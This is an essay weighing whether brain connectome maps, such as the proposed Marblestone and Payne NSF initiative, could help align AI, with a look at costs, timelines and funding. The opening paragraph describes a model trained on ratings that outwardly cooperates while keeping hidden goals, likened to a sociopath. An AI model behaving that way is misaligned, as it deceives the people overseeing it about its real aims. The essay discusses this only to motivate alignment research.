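Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers. Adam Marblestone, who runs the nonprofit Convergent Research, and Andrew Payne of E11 Bio think this training changes what a model does but may leave its hidden goals unchanged. In IFP's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, they compare such a model to a sociopath who can pass as cooperative without caring about anyone.

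They hope the brain has a better method. Genes cannot specify which neurons will come to represent a friend or a colleague, because each person learns those concepts after birth. Yet people have strong innate reactions to friends and colleagues. Byrnes has a theory of how the brain makes the link, which Marblestone explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, using a fear of spiders:

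1. A fixed circuit makes a person flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards them.
2. A second circuit learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens, using signals from the cortex.
3. Some of those signals come from neurons that represent the idea of a spider. They help with the prediction, so their connections to the second circuit last.
4. Later, when someone says there is a spider on the person's back, the second circuit responds, and the innate reaction follows.

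Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors and suspects that the brain has hundreds or thousands of them. An engineer could try something similar by building a few crude detectors into an AI system, perhaps for a smile or a cry, and letting the system learn which of its own concepts predict when those detectors will fire. The engineer would not have to find the concept of a person in distress among billions of learned numbers. But nobody knows which crude signals lead humans to become kind, or how the brain turns those signals into rewards. Advocates hope that brain maps would help answer both questions.

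Songbirds are among the best evidence that brains calculate rewards in this way. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay evidently by Marblestone, describes how a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memorised song. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. The reward therefore depends on the song the bird has learned and on whether it is singing to a mate, but this falls far short of showing how a person comes to care about strangers.

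As of December 2026, nobody appears to have used a connectome to make an AI system better aligned. The recent work is mostly theory, including Byrnes's preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), whose subtitle calls it a sketch. Marblestone told Patel that a friend had improved an image-recognition network in some ways by attaching a model of the early visual cortex to it. That is a practical use of neuroscience in AI, but it concerned vision rather than motives and did not require a whole-brain map.

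A funder could test part of the idea before paying for a brain map. Researchers could train small AI agents with built-in detectors and learned predictors, then check whether they treat others better in unfamiliar situations than agents trained with an ordinary reward do. If they didn't, the case for a map would be weaker.

Marblestone's reasons for studying rewards also conflict with one of Byrnes's. Byrnes considers research on the drives fairly safe because developers can build AGI without it. Marblestone suspects that specialised reward signals help explain why people learn so much from so little data. If Marblestone is right, developers would want to use the same signals to make AI more capable, and a map of the drives could speed up AGI as well as help align it.

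### What a map would add to current methods

Biologists now work out the circuits behind drives a few at a time. Scientific American describes how Catherine Dulac's laboratory studied about 6,000 neurons that control parenting in mice. Virgin male mice normally attack and kill pups, but they groomed them when the researchers activated these neurons. To find out how so few cells could organise such complicated behaviour, the researchers traced the cells' long fibres to other parts of the brain and imaged mice while they looked after pups.

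With a whole-brain map, a researcher could look up the inputs and outputs of every group of neurons instead of tracing the fibres separately for each one. They could also search for neurons that might play a particular role. For example, the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain, has an innate ability to detect faces, so neurons that receive its signals and connect to dopamine neurons might help make company rewarding. Marblestone told Patel that even basic facts are unknown, such as whether the front of the cortex connects to the hearing areas in the same way as it does to the visual areas. He said that learning such facts through one-off experiments takes an incredibly long time.

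No one seems to have counted how many groups of neurons biologists work out each year. At five a year, the 450 cell types in the human hypothalamus would take 90 years. But a map would speed up only part of the work, because researchers would still have to switch neurons on and off and watch what the animal does. If tracing connections takes half the time spent on each group, a map could at most double the pace. It could save more time if it showed biologists which groups they could ignore.

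Wiring alone also doesn't reveal what a circuit does, and Marblestone accepts that labelling the molecules would not fully solve this. He hopes researchers can train a machine-learning model to predict a brain's activity from its map, but they would need recordings of activity to train it on.

A wiring map may be particularly hard to rely on in the hypothalamus, because neurons there make heavy use of neuropeptides, chemical signals that can spread beyond the synapse and affect cells with no direct connection. E11 Bio told Byrnes that its method should show the receptors for these signals along with the wiring, which would help. Byrnes still expects any map to need a lot of interpretation and probably further experiments.

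### The Marblestone and Payne proposal

Marblestone and Payne published their proposal in August 2025, according to E11 Bio. They asked Congress to give the US National Science Foundation (NSF) an extra $30 million a year for five years to fund a Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative, which would map five brains and publish the results for anyone to use. About $50 million of the $150 million total would go on microscopes, robots and storage, and the rest on staff, supplies and computing.

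The five brains would come from a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews are highly territorial, and naked mole-rats live in colonies where most animals help raise the young of a few. Researchers could look for circuits that all five share and for differences that might explain their social behaviour.

IFP gives this schedule:

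| Year | Planned work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Install the microscopes, test the preparation of tissue and publish images of 10 cubic millimetres of brain |
| 2 | Finish the male mouse map, with cell types and the main neurotransmitters labelled |
| 3 | Label the reward circuits and release an online viewer that AI laboratories can search |
| 4 | Add the three other species and invite alignment researchers to hunt for steering circuits |
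| 5 | Complete the data, open the facility to outside users and plan medical and brain-inspired computing projects |

The schedule gives no date for the female mouse. A larger weakness is the plan to map only one brain from each species other than the mouse. If a vole's hypothalamus differed from a mouse's, researchers could not tell whether the difference was between species or between two individuals. Even a real species difference might have nothing to do with pairing, because voles and mice differ in many other ways. A comparison with the meadow vole, a close relative that doesn't form lasting pairs, would be more informative.

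Byrnes is seriously concerned that humans' social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, so a map of a mole-rat's brain might not include the drives that matter most. Marblestone told Patel that he would also like to map a human Steering Subsystem, but the 2025 proposal does not include one.

The budget works out at $30 million per brain, while Schons expects the first mouse connectome alone to cost at least $100 million. Marblestone and Payne argue that new methods could soon cut that cost to about $30 million, and that later brains would be cheaper because the equipment could be reused. Both have an interest in the claim, since Marblestone's organisation set up E11 Bio, which Payne runs and which is developing one of those methods. In his interview with Patel, Marblestone put the cost of significant progress, including the human work, at hundreds of millions to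 low billions of dollars.

The argument for public money is good because drug companies would struggle to profit from a map that everyone can use, and academic laboratories cannot easily put dozens of engineers on one project for five years. The initiative would instead be a focused research organisation. Such organisations usually start with $50 million to $100 million for five to seven years, according to *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*, so this one would be unusually large.

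### What became of the proposal

No government appears to have funded the initiative as proposed, but the NSF has since adopted much of the funding model behind it. The proposal was designed to fit X-Labs, a scheme for independent research teams that another author in the same IFP collection had suggested. In May 2026, NSF announced $1.5 billion over ten years for an X-Labs programme. Its first two topics were quantum systems and scientific instruments for sensing and imaging.

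A brain-mapping team could have applied under the imaging topic. Stony Brook University's *NSF X-Labs Initiative* lists a deadline of 13 July 2026 and awards of up to $1.5 million for a nine-month planning phase, followed by up to $50 million a year for two to three years. The second phase could more than cover the $30 million a year that Marblestone and Payne wanted. But the topic is about building instruments, so a team would have to present its map as a way to develop or test them.

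In September, NSF completed the 2026 list with AI for physical systems, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics", none of which is about brain mapping. The planning phase was due to start in December, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. No connectomics team is publicly known to have won a place.

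Other public funding for related work has continued. The NIH has reissued a call for technology to map connections across whole brains, with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027 (NJIT, *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*). In April 2026, Convergent Research and the British research agency ARIA launched Meridial, which will develop ways to map connectivity in living brains (Convergent Research, 2026). Neither is an alignment project, but both might produce tools that an alignment project could use.

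### Whether the results would come in time

If a connectomics team had won one of the X-Labs places and kept to the 2025 schedule, its planning phase would end around September 2027. The first mouse map would follow in late 2029 and the full set in late 2032. The 2026 memo forecasts AGI between 2031 and 2036, so researchers might have a few years, or no time, to interpret the maps and try the results in AI systems.

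Marblestone concedes much of this point. He told Patel in December 2025 that the research would not be very practical or relevant if AI transformed the world within a couple of years, though his own guess was closer to ten. The Asterisk essay also warns against presenting the work as a near-term route to alignment, and suggests that testing Byrnes's theory would take brain-mapping megaprojects and more than a few years.

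Imaging a brain takes years, so there is still a reason to start early. If AI systems become good enough to interpret brain maps quickly, a finished set of maps could become much more useful shortly before AGI arrives. The maps would not help if AGI arrived first, or if developers had already settled on a different way to train it.

A deeper disagreement is about what AGI will be like. Byrnes thinks language models will stop improving before they reach AGI, and that developers will then turn to systems that learn continuously, as brains do. Such a system would need something like a Steering Subsystem. The Asterisk essay accepts that if language models are enough to reach AGI, Byrnes's theory has little bearing on AI safety.

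Language models have not stalled so far, which makes it more likely that they and their successors will be enough to reach AGI. Marblestone does not strongly claim that they will fail, only that they look oddly different from a brain. Even a funder who agrees with him should therefore discount the benefit of a brain map by the chance that AGI will not be brain-like.

### The neglect argument

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* claims that any funder entering emulation research "can have outsized impact", because the field is small and its money is scattered across many academic grants. The survey also finds that the main obstacle is a shortage of good data, which money can buy. The capacity to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 14 years, which is too slow for a funder who expects AGI sooner.

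However, a funder could have a large influence on the small field of brain emulation without doing much to reduce AI risk. Doubling the number of emulation specialists, for example, could have no effect on how anyone trains an AI system. Connectomics is also much less neglected than emulation, because governments in several countries fund it.

The neglected part is narrower than the survey suggests. Few people are trying to work out how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce social drives, and even fewer are trying to turn the answers into AI training methods. Byrnes's work is mostly theoretical, and Marblestone told Patel that academics have little incentive to join Byrnes because it is hard to say what the next experiment would be or how a student could publish it. A safety funder could support this work without funding any brain maps.

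No large safety funder appears to have replied publicly to Byrnes's argument or to the 2025 proposal. A funder might prefer research on today's language models partly because it is much quicker to test. Researchers can try out a new deception detector on a language model this month, but they may have to wait until the 2030s to learn whether a reward circuit copied from a vole works.

### Why a small grant might be worth making

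Even a funder who prefers research on language models might put a little money into brain mapping, because it could pay off in the situation where that research turns out to be least useful.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is an 80% chance AGI will come from language models and a 20% chance it will be brain-like. Suppose also that the world spends $1 billion a year on safety for the first kind and $10 million on safety for the second. If every doubling of spending in an area brings the same benefit, the value of the next dollar is proportional to the chance that the area matters, divided by current spending on it.

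1. For language models, the next dollar is worth 0.8 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0008 units, with spending in millions.
2. For brain-like AI, it is worth 0.2 ÷ 10 = 0.02 units, or 25 times as much.
3. Research on drives is less likely to succeed. If it is only a tenth as productive, the next dollar is worth 0.002 units, which is still 2.5 times as much.
4. The advantage disappears once spending on brain-like AI reaches $25 million a year, because 0.2 × 0.1 ÷ 25 = 0.0008.

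On these numbers, a $10 million grant would be worth making. The Marblestone and Payne programme would raise spending to $40 million a year, but its last $15 million a year would do more good elsewhere. These conclusions depend heavily on the third step. If research on drives were only a twenty-fifth as productive as research on language models, even the first extra dollar would have no advantage.

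The model also depends on a small amount of money buying something useful, which may not hold for maps. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain at $10 million or more, and that is about 2% of the whole brain. If researchers took that block from the hypothalamus, they would cut many of the fibres that connect it to the rest of the brain. The parenting neurons, for instance, work through a circuit that extends well beyond the hypothalamus. A partial map could show local wiring but not where many of the signals come from or go.

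Smaller grants may therefore be better spent on other things. The survey's ideas for $1 million or more include labelling about 100 kinds of molecule in brain tissue, which would help with neuropeptides, and lobbying governments to invest in science. If $1 million of lobbying raised the chance of a $150 million public programme by two percentage points, it would bring in $3 million on average. The small projects that Davi Bock described to The Transmitter could also include comparing the same part of the hypothalamus in several voles and mice.
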